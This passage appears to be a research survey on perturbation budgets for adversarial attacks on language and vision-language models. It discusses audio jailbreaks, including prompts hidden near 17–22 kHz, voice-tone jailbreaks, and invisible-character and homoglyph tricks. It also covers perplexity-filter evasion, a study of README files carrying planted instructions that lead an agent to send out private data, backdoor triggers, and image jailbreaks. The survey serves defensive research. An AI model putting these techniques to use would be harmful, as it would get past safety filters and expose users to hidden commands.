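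After 13 rounds, most clips scored below 4, which Song and colleagues treat as difficult to understand. They then applied 13 rounds to the whole benchmark, transcribed the recordings with a speech recognition program and compared the transcripts with those of the originals. They used the average similarity, 0.638, as their threshold for preserving meaning. This threshold is surprisingly loose, because most clips were already hard to understand after 13 rounds. In the attack itself, they stopped at ten rounds and checked by hand that the altered recordings were intelligible.

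The attack results suggest that the altered recordings still lost some meaning. Song and colleagues compared the plain and altered recordings on five models and first counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. By this measure, the altered recordings succeeded more often on all five, with the rate rising from 23.5% to 31.4% for GPT-4o and from 61.1% to 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But when GPT-4o judged the replies, it found fewer policy violations with the altered recordings on all five models. For replies from GPT-4o itself, the share judged to violate policy fell from 35.0% to 24.9%.

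The replies also became less relevant to the prompts, probably because the models sometimes misrecognized the altered speech and gave harmless answers to something else. A refusal-phrase count classifies such answers as jailbreaks, so making a recording harder to understand can raise the apparent success rate.

### Sound near the upper limit of hearing

Ling and colleagues instead shifted a spoken jailbreak prompt up to between 17 and 22 kHz and played it through an ordinary loudspeaker. Most adults hear little or nothing in that range, but a nearby phone records the prompt as normal speech.

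This works because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. The output also includes a small part that depends on the square of the input. In a simplified version of the attack, the speech m(t) controls the strength of a high tone with frequency f. Squaring the result gives

$$\big[(1+m)\cos(2\pi f t)\big]^2 = \frac{(1+m)^2}{2} + \frac{(1+m)^2}{2}\cos(4\pi f t)$$

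The first term equals ½ + m + m²/2, so it contains the original speech, m, and some distortion. The second term is a tone at twice the original frequency, which the microphone's filter removes. Ling and colleagues measured how loudspeakers and microphones distort the sound and adjusted the signal in advance to compensate.

A perturbation budget is of little use in assessing this attack. The signal can be strong in the room because listeners can barely hear it. Ling and colleagues report a level of about 70 dB at one metre, the same as the playback level in their listening test. If the hidden signal and the background sound were equally strong, the SNR would be 0 dB. The model receives a recording that contains clear speech, which need not resemble any harmless original.

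In a test of the attack with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, Grok-4 complied with 78% at a distance of one metre and 76% at four metres, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. A separate program transcribed the recording, so Grok-4 received only the text of the jailbreak.

The researchers recruited 32 people aged 21 to 63 for the listening test, who sat about one metre from a loudspeaker. Each person heard two labelled samples, one with only background sound and one that also contained a hidden prompt. They then heard a third sample and decided which of the first two it matched, a procedure called an ABX test. Someone who can't hear the difference should be right half the time. The researchers repeated the test with five kinds of background sound.

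| Background | Right answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 52.1% | 0.61 |
| Office | 47.5% | 0.52 |
| Restaurant | 48.3% | 0.72 |
| Park | 52.5% | 0.52 |
| Street | 49.2% | 0.83 |

The p-value is the probability that guessing alone would produce a result at least this far from 50%. None of the results comes close to showing that people heard the signal. When participants compared the two labelled samples directly, their average ratings were at least 4.92 out of 5, where 5 meant indistinguishable.

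This is a much better test of concealment than the other two, because it included clean recordings and asked people to find a difference. Participants could also compare the samples directly, which should make any difference easier to hear.

A test can still miss a few people with unusually good hearing. Ling and colleagues do not state the number of trials, but all five p-values match 192 answers per background, or six per person. If four of the 32 participants had heard the signal every time and the rest had guessed, the expected score would have been 56%, which would not have been statistically significant with 192 answers. Combining the five backgrounds gives stronger evidence, because the average score was almost exactly 50% and the margin of error with about 960 answers is roughly three percentage points. Perhaps two such listeners could still have gone undetected.

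The test included nobody under 21, which is a more serious gap. High-frequency hearing declines with age, so children and teenagers are the most likely to notice a sound at 17 kHz. Ling and colleagues also do not break the results down by age. A different loudspeaker might change the results too, since cheap or overloaded speakers can produce audible sounds from a signal that should be inaudible.

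Even if nobody hears the prompt, a spoken answer could reveal the attack. The harmful answer would also go to the device's owner, who never asked for it, so it's hard to see what an outside attacker would gain from a jailbreak alone. Ling and colleagues point out that the same method could deliver other commands, which seems a more plausible use, but their experiments covered only jailbreaks.

### Changing the words and the tone of voice

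A user who wants a forbidden answer can speak to the model. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much tone of voice matters in such attacks. They took an existing text jailbreak called DeepInception, which wraps a harmful request in layers of fiction, and had a speech program read it in a neutral voice and in five other styles, such as authoritative or playful. The table gives success rates on the 520 requests in AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge.

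| Model | Written text | Neutral voice | Authoritative voice | Best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44% | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86% | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 56% | 79% | 85% |

An authoritative voice raised the success rate on GPT-4o Realtime by about six percentage points over a neutral voice, and by less on Gemini. The paper's results for Qwen are inconsistent. One table suggests a large effect, but another gives a success rate of 80% for a neutral voice, which would leave almost no benefit from an authoritative one. Choosing the best of five styles after the test also exaggerates the effect a little, because part of the winner's lead may be luck.

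The wording had a much greater effect than the tone. When Yu and colleagues removed the fictional story and made harmful requests directly, GPT-4o complied with 5% of them in writing and 6% in speech, whether the voice was neutral or authoritative. They conclude that tone alone is not enough to overcome the training of current models. When they tried 20 prompts recorded by human speakers, an authoritative delivery raised the success rate by ten percentage points over a plain one on both models tested, but that is a difference of only two prompts on each.

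Yu and colleagues describe their method as more effective than acoustic perturbation, but their experiments don't test this. They compared it with AdvWave, an audio attack that can alter sound directly if the attacker has full access to a model. In the version they describe for models without such access, a language model rewrites the prompt over 30 rounds and a speech program reads it in a standard voice. Letting the program choose a style in each round raised the success rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 89% to 95%. Both versions use a rewritten prompt read aloud without added noise.

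The results do show that a spoken jailbreak can work well without any hidden signal. As with written jailbreaks, there is no harmless original to compare with, so an SNR limit would be meaningless. Yu and colleagues did not test what listeners thought of the recordings. Anyone in the room could hear the whole story and the request inside it, but that would not hinder a user who is alone with a voice assistant.

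## Budgets for text: length, fluency and invisible characters

An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255 or add a hiss too quiet to hear, but text consists of separate characters, so even the smallest ordinary edit changes the characters the reader sees. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are therefore never entirely indistinguishable. A small edit can also change the meaning completely. In one of their examples, replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 reverses the comparison.

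Researchers who attack text models usually limit the number of edits, the change in meaning or the loss of fluency. Morris and colleagues add a limit on suspicion, meaning that a reader should not think anyone has modified the text. Which limits apply depends on the attacker. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker has to keep the grammar correct, but people who download a pirated document care only that they can understand it. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework could look odd in an academic paper.

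### Counting edits and comparing meanings

The simplest budget is a count. For characters, researchers often use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They may also count words, or tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model processes as single units. Counts are exact but a poor guide to how much the edits affect meaning or readability. Adding "not" to a sentence takes four characters, including the space, and reverses its meaning, while a line full of misspellings can be dozens of edits away from the original and still be readable.

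Attacks can limit the change in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent words or sentences. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and is 1 when the directions are identical. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. TextFooler accepts a replacement only if its cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.5.

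Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28, below the 4 the researchers considered acceptable. They then raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The ratings rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset.

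The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop. Removing it raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check changed it by less than two percentage points. The same classifiers can therefore look almost defenceless or fairly robust, depending on how close in meaning a synonym has to be.

Loose limits had also distorted a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's inventors had reported that it succeeded more often than an older attack, GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits, GeneticAttack had the slightly higher success rate, 95% to TextFooler's 91% under the loose limits and 12% to 11% under the strict ones. But GeneticAttack needed at least 40 times as many queries to the model.

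### Whether readers find altered text suspicious

Morris and colleagues also showed judges a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences from film reviews and asked which ones a computer had altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's usual output and 58.8% with the stricter version, where guessing would give 50%. If the judges favoured neither answer, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 and 0.4.

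In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger survey, with 378 people and nine attacks that replace words. Participants read reviews of up to 50 words and knew that a program had replaced words in some of them. They flagged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals, which gives a d′ of 1.05, almost the same as for TextFooler in the earlier study. By this measure, replacing words was slightly more noticeable than image noise at 8/255 in the survey by Zhao and colleagues (d′ of 0.88), though the tasks are very different.

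The attacks changed up to 40% of the words in a text. Readers became more suspicious and found the text less clear as more words were changed. But the number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether readers still recognised a review as positive or negative. Readers correctly labelled 72% of the altered texts, compared with 89% of the originals. A cap on the number of edits may therefore make a text look less suspicious without doing much to preserve its meaning.

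An attack can also do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other. Readers flagged only 51% of the texts from an attack called BAE, fewer than for most of the others, but they labelled just 55% of the texts correctly, when guessing would have got 50%. Another attack, IGA, preserved the label in 88% of cases, but readers flagged 59% of its texts.

Papers that introduce attacks have often relied on weaker evidence. *Is BERT Really Robust?* used two judges for each task. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes most of its altered texts as "humanly imperceptible", apparently because volunteers gave the correct label to 77% of them in one dataset and 84% in another. Correct labels are evidence only that the content survived, as with the intelligibility tests for audio.

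The participants in these surveys knew about the alterations. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 15 people to review README files, which explain how to install and use a program, and to suggest ways to make them clearer, without mentioning security. The files contained planted instructions meant to make an AI agent send private data to an outsider. None of the 45 reviews identified these instructions as suspicious, although 40% mentioned odd grammar or phrasing and about 7% expressed a vague concern about the content.

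The study had only 15 participants, so the true share of such readers who would spot the instructions could still be as high as 18%. Kao and colleagues give no comparable figures for clean files, so it's unclear how many of the comments about phrasing were due to the planted text. The instructions were in plain view and easy to understand. They probably passed review because they resembled ordinary setup steps, and neither an edit count nor a fluency score would measure that resemblance.

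### A limit of thirty tokens

Researchers can limit how much text an attacker may add in a jailbreak. Carlini and colleagues set the limit at 30 tokens in a 2023 experiment. An attack called ARCA succeeded in 8% of attempts on the aligned model Vicuna when the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, and in 6% when they came before it. With the tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded in 2% of attempts on LLaMA, a related model without explicit alignment training. LLaMA thus seemed at least as safe as Vicuna despite lacking that training, which suggests that the attack was weak.

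To create tests with known solutions, the researchers used brute force to find short sequences of tokens that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare continuation. They then tested whether two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11% of these tests and GBDA solved 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 31% and 10%, so the search method limited them more than the length limit did.

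Carlini and colleagues correctly conjectured that better attacks would succeed against aligned text models. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer attacks, GCG and PRS, on a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. GCG added 20 tokens and succeeded on 70% of harmful requests. PRS added 25 tokens, plus a fixed template around the request, and succeeded on 98%. The comparison with the 2023 results is rough because the attacks had different goals, but the low success rates in 2023 did not mean that 30 tokens were too few to break an aligned model.

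### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

The text that GCG and PRS add often looks like gibberish, which a limit on fluency might exclude. Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If K tokens have the probabilities p₁ to p_K, then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_K}\right)^{1/K}$$

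Suppose a model gives the last three words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.01, or about 4.6. On average, each word is as hard to predict as a choice among 4.6 equally likely words. If an attacker replaces the last word with one that has a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 126.

Schwinn and colleagues mention perplexity among the first attempts to constrain attacks on language models. Earlier filters calculated it with a large language model, often the one under attack. Boreiko and colleagues object that scores from different models aren't comparable and take a lot of compute to calculate. They also object that an attacker can fool the neural network that produces the scores, and they replaced the network with a table of counts.

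The bigram model (an N-gram model with N equal to 2) is based on how often each token followed each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code. The probability of a token given the one before it is the count for the pair divided by the count for the first token. Every pair's count is increased by one so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. Longer sequences worked less well because too many of those in ordinary text were missing from the counts.

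The filter calculates the perplexity of every run of eight tokens in a prompt and rejects the prompt if any run reaches the limit. To set this limit, the researchers scored ten million runs of ordinary text that they had kept out of the counts. They chose 38,276, which let through 99.9% of these runs and 99.9% of a separate collection of instructions written for chatbots, but none of 95 gibberish suffixes made with GCG.

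This limit is lenient. A run of eight tokens contains seven pairs. Suppose six of them each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the seventh never occurred in the data, so its probability is about 1 in a trillion at worst. The perplexity is then at most (10¹⁸ × 10¹²)^(1/7), or about 19,300, and the run still passes. The filter allows a single bizarre pair, such as a strange name, but not several close together.

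### How the filter changes the ranking of attacks

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests and a language model as the judge. The attackers had full access to the models. GCG and PRS repeatedly change individual tokens and keep the changes that make the model more likely to comply. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST use a language model to produce the wording, so their prompts are usually more fluent.

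The researchers first ran each attack in its original form. They then adapted it to the filter, mainly by discarding candidate text during the search if the filter would reject it.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

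The paper prints an average of 9% for the unchanged GCG attack with the filter, but its results for the ten models average 1%.

When the attacks were adapted to the filter, the original ranking returned and the success rate of PRS fell by only seven percentage points. The drop varied by model, with the success rate falling from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Testing the filter only against existing attacks would wrongly suggest that it stops the two strongest and that fluent prompts are now the main danger. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

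In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests, the bigram filter raised the computation that PRS needed by about half and lowered its success rate from 90% to 62%. Replacing the bigram filter with one based on Llama 2's own perplexity left the success rate at 62% but made the attack take about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues think such a filter creates a false sense of security, because researchers with limited computing power may fail to break it and conclude that the model is robust.

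### Fluent to a filter, odd to a reader

A perplexity limit does not guarantee that a prompt looks natural. For Llama 2 7B, the adapted PRS attack lowered the median bigram perplexity of its suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just inside the limit. One published example is mostly English words mixed with scraps of code, and it doesn't form a coherent sentence. Boreiko and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge how natural the prompts looked. Two of them labelled 2,000 model replies, but only to check whether the automated judges recognised harmful answers.

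This hardly matters to a jailbreaking user, who mainly has to get past software. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends a perplexity check for deployed systems, so their limit is a reasonable model of what a provider might install. Setting the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes also ties it to the number of harmless prompts the provider would turn away.

But "ordinary text" here mostly means English. When the researchers translated their 300 requests, the filter rejected 29% of the German versions, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the English originals and none of the Chinese. The same budget is therefore much stricter for Finnish than for Chinese.

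A separate experiment shows that text can get past a perplexity filter and still be easy for people to spot. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) studies backdoors, in which someone tampers with a model so that it misbehaves whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. The triggers could evade a perplexity-based defence, but 97% of 34 participants picked out the text containing one of them in a test with five options per question. After the researchers reworded that trigger to suit its context, the figure fell to 44%. For another reworded trigger it was 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

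The rewording hardly affected how well the attack worked. An attacker may therefore be able to avoid suspicion without making the attack much less effective, but a low perplexity score alone is not evidence of success.

### Characters that readers cannot see

Edits to a text are usually visible, but Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes invisible characters that take up no space on the screen. *Fall of Giants* (2021) points out that an attacker can insert any number of them into a sentence without changing how it looks. Other characters, called homoglyphs, have different numbers but look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of the letter "a". *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) also describes control characters that reorder the displayed text or hide characters, so that a person and a program read different things.

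These changes can have a large effect because of how models divide text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, but an invisible character in the middle can break it into several unfamiliar pieces. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used this kind of attack to hide evidence from fact-checking systems. It explains that the inserted characters aren't in the models' vocabularies, so the models receive the wrong word fragments or a marker for unknown text. The attack had a budget for the total number of changes, but with invisible characters such a budget doesn't limit what people notice. Inserting fifty of them raises the Levenshtein distance by fifty without changing what appears on the screen.

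A perplexity filter would probably flag a run of invisible characters, because they are rare in most ordinary text. Software can therefore detect some changes that no reader could see. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of lookalike characters, and a program could use these to replace lookalikes with the usual characters before the model reads the text. Deleting every invisible character is riskier, because some writing systems use them to control how letters join or which way the text runs.

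The trick also works outside the laboratory. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that messages containing invisible characters or homoglyphs arrived intact over SMS and its newer replacement, RCS, and looked identical on Android and iOS phones. These characters let spammers get past spam filters without odd spellings that might put recipients off.

Characters that only resemble the originals may be easier to notice than ones that look identical. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), replacing letters with similar-looking ones sharply reduced the performance of language programs but affected people only mildly or not at all. Readers who managed the task may still have noticed the strange letters.

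Malicious third parties have more to gain from invisible characters than other attackers do. An honest user might read a document on screen, find nothing wrong and pass it to a model that receives different text. People have already found hidden text in real documents and web pages. A jailbreaking user could also use invisible characters to break up words that an input filter would otherwise detect.

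## What happens to attack success when the budget changes

The choice of perturbation budget can affect how robust a model appears only if attacks succeed more often under a looser budget. Researchers have tested this for images since 2023 by attacking the same model under several budgets and comparing the success rates. They have found that how much a looser budget helps depends on the model, the attack and the attacker's goal.

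### Jailbreak pictures in 2023

Qi and colleagues had full access to MiniGPT-4, an open model built on Vicuna. They altered their photograph of a panda to make the model as likely as possible to write 66 derogatory sentences, then tested whether the picture had wider effects. In one test, they paired it with 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored the replies with an automated classifier. In another, they paired it with 40 direct requests for harmful material and judged ten replies to each by hand.

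| Limit on the picture | Toxic continuations | Harmful replies to direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 34.8% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 67% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 78% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 79% |
| None | 66.0% | 82% |

The last column is a weighted average, calculated from the paper's separate results for four kinds of request. The weights are group sizes of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests, inferred from the paper's percentages.

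Success rose quickly and then levelled off. More than half of the total increase in each column had appeared by 16/255, and removing the limit added little to what 64/255 achieved. In the first row, the model wrote toxic text for about a third of the prompts even with an ordinary panda image, so the attack at 16/255 accounted for only about 19 of the 53.6 percentage points.

In a few cases, attack success fell as the limit grew. For requests that express hostility to humanity as a whole, it fell from 73% at 32/255 to 53% at 64/255. There were only three such requests, though, so the drop amounts to six replies out of 30.

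In principle, a looser limit can't weaken the best possible attack, because it still permits every picture that the tighter limit did. In the notation used earlier for the attacker's search, if ε₁ ≤ ε₂, then

$$\max_{d(x,x')\le \varepsilon_1} L\big(f(x')\big) \;\le\; \max_{d(x,x')\le \varepsilon_2} L\big(f(x')\big)$$

A measured drop must therefore come from chance, an imperfect search, or a test score other than the one the search optimized. All three may have contributed here. The search targeted 66 particular sentences, while the tests scored replies to other prompts. The attack without a limit also started from random noise instead of the panda, so it could easily have ended at a less effective picture.

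The same study shows that budgets for different kinds of input are hard to compare. An attack that added 32 tokens of text instead of altering the image produced toxic continuations 54.8% of the time, about as often as an image attack at 16/255. On the direct requests, the text attack succeeded only about 46% of the time, against 67% for the image attack. Whether the two budgets are equally useful to an attacker therefore depends on the test. The text attack also took about 12 times as much computation, and Qi and colleagues caution that better text attacks might narrow the gap.

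In 2023, Carlini and colleagues ran image attacks with no limit on how much the image could change, and every attack succeeded. They stopped each search as soon as it succeeded and measured how much the image had changed.

| Model | Success | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, trained on human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
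| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |

These distances can't be converted into 255ths because the paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values. According to one passage, the attack drew each starting pixel uniformly at random, but an appendix describes the starting pictures with a bell curve, whose values have no fixed range. The distances are also a poor guide to visibility because the researchers measured them on randomly generated pictures, where a person would hardly notice a little more noise.

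LLaVA failed after a change about a third as large as MiniGPT-4 needed. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the distances in the table differ by a factor of only 2.9 to 4.5. The attack stopped at its first success and didn't search for the smallest change that would work, so even smaller changes might have been enough.

### Transfer attacks on models from 2026

Attacks on closed models have to transfer from other models, which is harder. Qi and colleagues tested transfer to a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, the most strongly aligned of their three models. It produced toxic text for 9% of prompts with a clean picture and 52% with an adversarial picture computed on the model itself, but 18% and 21% with adversarial pictures computed on the other two models.

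Zhao and colleagues tested their attack, M-Attack-V2, at several budgets on closed models released in 2026. The attack tries to make a model describe a different photograph from the one it receives, rather than to jailbreak it. It pairs each photograph with a target photograph and alters the first until four openly available image encoders represent parts of it much as they represent the target. The researchers then sent the altered photographs to the closed models, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored how well each description matched the target. A score of 0.3 was enough to count as a success.

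| Model | M-Attack at 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | M-Attack-V2 at 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 18% | 40% | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 12% | 24% | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 75% | 95% | 57% | 98% | 100% |

The budget changes which models appear equally vulnerable. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 fooled Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol equally often, but at 16/255 it fooled Gemini 94% of the time and Sol 64%. Its success rates on Gemini and Grok differed by 37 percentage points at 4/255 but only six at 16/255, where it nearly always fooled both. Differences between models can be hard to see when the budget is so tight that almost every attack fails or so loose that almost every attack succeeds.

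Small differences in this table mean little, because each figure comes from only 100 pairs of photographs. Under the same 16/255 limit, the paper's main experiment gives 60% for Astra instead of 68%, and a run with 1,000 pairs gives 53%. For Luna, the three figures are 58%, 76% and 61%. This variation can't explain the gap between Astra and Grok, which is far too large at all three budgets.

The success rate also depends on how strict the test is. Human annotators listed keywords for each target photograph. At 16/255, Astra's description matched all the keywords for only 21% of the pictures, and Grok's did for 50%. Many descriptions that pass the 0.3 threshold evidently resemble the target only in part.

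### A better attack at the same budget

Improving the attack can raise the success rate as much as doubling the budget. On four of the five models, M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 succeeded more often than the original M-Attack at 16/255. The exception was Gemini, where M-Attack-V2 reached 69% and the original reached 88%. On GPT-6 Luna, with the budget held at 8/255, switching from the original attack to M-Attack-V2 raised the success rate from 12% to 49%.

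Part of the improvement comes from larger pixel changes. At 8/255, the new attack changed pixel values by a root-mean-square of about 6.4 levels, compared with 5.1 for the old one. But the old attack at 16/255 changed them by about 9.4 levels and usually did worse than the new attack at 8/255, so the size of the change can't explain most of the improvement.

Testing a model under a loose limit reveals little about it if the attack is poor. At 16/255, AttackVLM, from 2023, succeeded against Grok on 1% of pictures, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded on all of them. The choice of open models also matters. When Zhao and colleagues added two encoders to the existing four, success on GPT-6 Astra at 16/255 rose from 60% to 73% in the main experiment.

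*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that success rose similarly steeply with the budget in experiments on manipulating the identities that models report. Success was near zero on every model at 4/255 and much higher at 16/255. The main experiments used 8/255 as a compromise between attack success and picture quality, although the noise was still visible in some pictures. The paper suggests that strong transfer between models inherently requires larger changes. M-Attack-V2 is a counterexample, since it fooled Grok with 57% of pictures at 4/255. The size of the change an attacker needs seems to depend on both the target and the attack.

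Smaller changes can be enough when an attack doesn't have to transfer between models. Schlarmann and Hein's white-box attack planted a short sentence in 52% of captions at 1/255. At 4/255, *Attention Hijacking* (2026) reports success rates of 85% on questions similar to those used to compute the picture and 74% on unrelated questions, but the transfer it tested was between questions, not models. The failure of most transfer attacks at 4/255 therefore doesn't show that a public model is safe at that limit.

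### Curves that don't rise

A looser budget sometimes seems to make no difference. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* tested attacks meant to make models describe a randomly chosen target picture instead of the image they were given. Success on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B passed 45% at the larger budgets, but on Phi-3.5-Vision, which the paper describes as highly robust, it stayed around 2% at every budget.

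A flat curve can also mean that the attack doesn't work. The check with an unlimited attacker described earlier can help detect this, since that attacker could send the picture of the lamp itself. If the search still failed at limits where the target was plainly visible in the altered picture, the problem would be in the search.

*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that instead aims to make a model waste time and electricity on very long replies. On one set of photographs, raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 increased the average reply from 197 to 373 words and the waiting time from 10 to almost 20 seconds. Raising it further did not consistently strengthen the attack. As with the panda, the plateau may reflect an imperfect search, so a change of 16/255 could do more damage than these results suggest.

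Researchers also can't reliably estimate attack success at a smaller budget by shrinking a perturbation made for a larger one, because this can underestimate the risk. *Beyond Random Starts* tested this with a network trained to produce perturbations at 16/255. Halving every change, or cutting off everything beyond 8/255, did not preserve the attack's effectiveness. When the researchers retrained the network at 8/255 and used its output as the starting point for another attack, success reached 25.4%.

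### Fooling the model without being noticed

An attacker who needs to escape notice wants a picture that fools the model and also gets past the person looking at it. A larger budget helps with the first and hurts the second. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen is

$$P(\varepsilon) = S(\varepsilon)\,\big(1 - D(\varepsilon)\big)$$

where S is the attack success rate and D is the share of altered pictures that people flag. In the user study of M-Attack-V2 described earlier, participants missed 72.6% of altered pictures at 8/255 and 58% at 16/255. For GPT-6 Astra, the chance is 0.44 × 0.726, or about 32%, at 8/255 and 0.68 × 0.58, or about 39%, at 16/255. For Grok, it is about 71% at 8/255 and 58% at 16/255.

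The attacker therefore does better with the larger budget against Astra and with the smaller one against Grok. Doubling the budget helps the attacker only if it multiplies the success rate by more than about 1.25 (72.6/58). That is impossible for Grok, because the attack already fooled it 98% of the time at 8/255.

Those participants knew to look for alterations. By the earlier estimate, people who tolerate only one false alarm per thousand clean pictures would flag about 1.4% of altered pictures at 8/255 and 11% at 16/255. The table gives the results under both assumptions.

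| Model | Viewers told to look, 8/255 | Viewers told to look, 16/255 | Rarely suspicious viewers, 8/255 | Rarely suspicious viewers, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 39% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 34% | 48% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 55% | 68% | 84% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71% | 58% | 97% | 89% |

If viewers are less suspicious, the larger budget is the better choice for every model except Grok. The smallest budget, 4/255, can't be the best choice for any of the five models under either assumption. Even if nobody noticed a change of that size, the chance of success would be only 13% for Astra and 57% for Grok.

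Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A photograph with large smooth areas might make the noise easier to see and also affect how well the attack works. Without assuming independence, the true chance could lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; S - D) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(S,\; 1 - D)$$

For Grok, this gives 71% to 73% at 8/255 and exactly 58% at 16/255, so the smaller budget remains better regardless of how fooling the model and escaping notice are related. For Astra, the ranges are 17% to 44% at 8/255 and 26% to 58% at 16/255, which overlap so much that the order could be reversed.

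The result for Astra also depends on which success rate is used. Using the 60% from the main experiment instead of 68% reduces the chance at 16/255 to about 35%, still slightly above the 32% at 8/255. The 53% from the larger run of 1,000 pairs would reduce it to 31%, but there is no 8/255 figure for those pairs to compare it with. The calculation also assumes that the pictures in the user study were typical of those in the attack tests, and that nobody becomes suspicious because the model's description is wrong.

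An attacker with access to the target model may not have to settle for average results either, because they can alter many photographs, try each one privately, and publish one that works. At 4/255, about one picture in eight fooled Astra, so an attacker would need about eight attempts on average. If a picture that fools the model once keeps fooling it, only visibility still matters, so the best budget is the smallest one at which any suitable picture works. The success rate is then a better measure of how many pictures the attacker must try than of the risk to the victim.

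### Disrupting an answer and planting one

The success rate also depends on what the attacker wants the model to write. *VisInject* separates two outcomes that researchers often combine: whether the altered picture changes the model's answer, and whether it makes the model include something the attacker chose.

The attacker chose a short phrase, such as an instruction to visit a particular website, and the user asked an ordinary question about the picture. The experiments all used a budget of 16/255, with seven phrases, seven pictures and four small open models. They produced 6,615 pairs of replies, each with one reply to the clean picture and one to the altered picture.

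| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording changed, according to a text-matching program | 66.4% |
| Answer changed substantially or completely, according to a language model | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% |
| The chosen phrase, word for word or nearly so | 0.030% |

The last row represents two replies. Disruption was about 90 times as common as any trace of the chosen phrase by the text-matching program's measure of disruption, and about 60 times as common by the language model's. At one point the paper attributes the factor of 90 to the language model's measure, but that doesn't match the paper's numbers.

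The overall disruption rate of about 66% hides an even larger difference between models. The program found changes in at least 98.6% of replies from three of them and in none of the 2,205 replies from the fourth, BLIP-2. BLIP-2's replies make up a third of the total, so the overall rate mainly reflects how often the researchers tested that model.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison of attacks computed on two, three and four models, which had disruption rates of 50%, 66% and 75%. Each attack was tested on the models used to compute it. BLIP-2 was always one of them, so it supplied a half, a third and a quarter of the replies. Disruption would rise this way if BLIP-2's replies rarely changed and every other model's changed nearly every time, so the rise doesn't show that using more models made the attack stronger.

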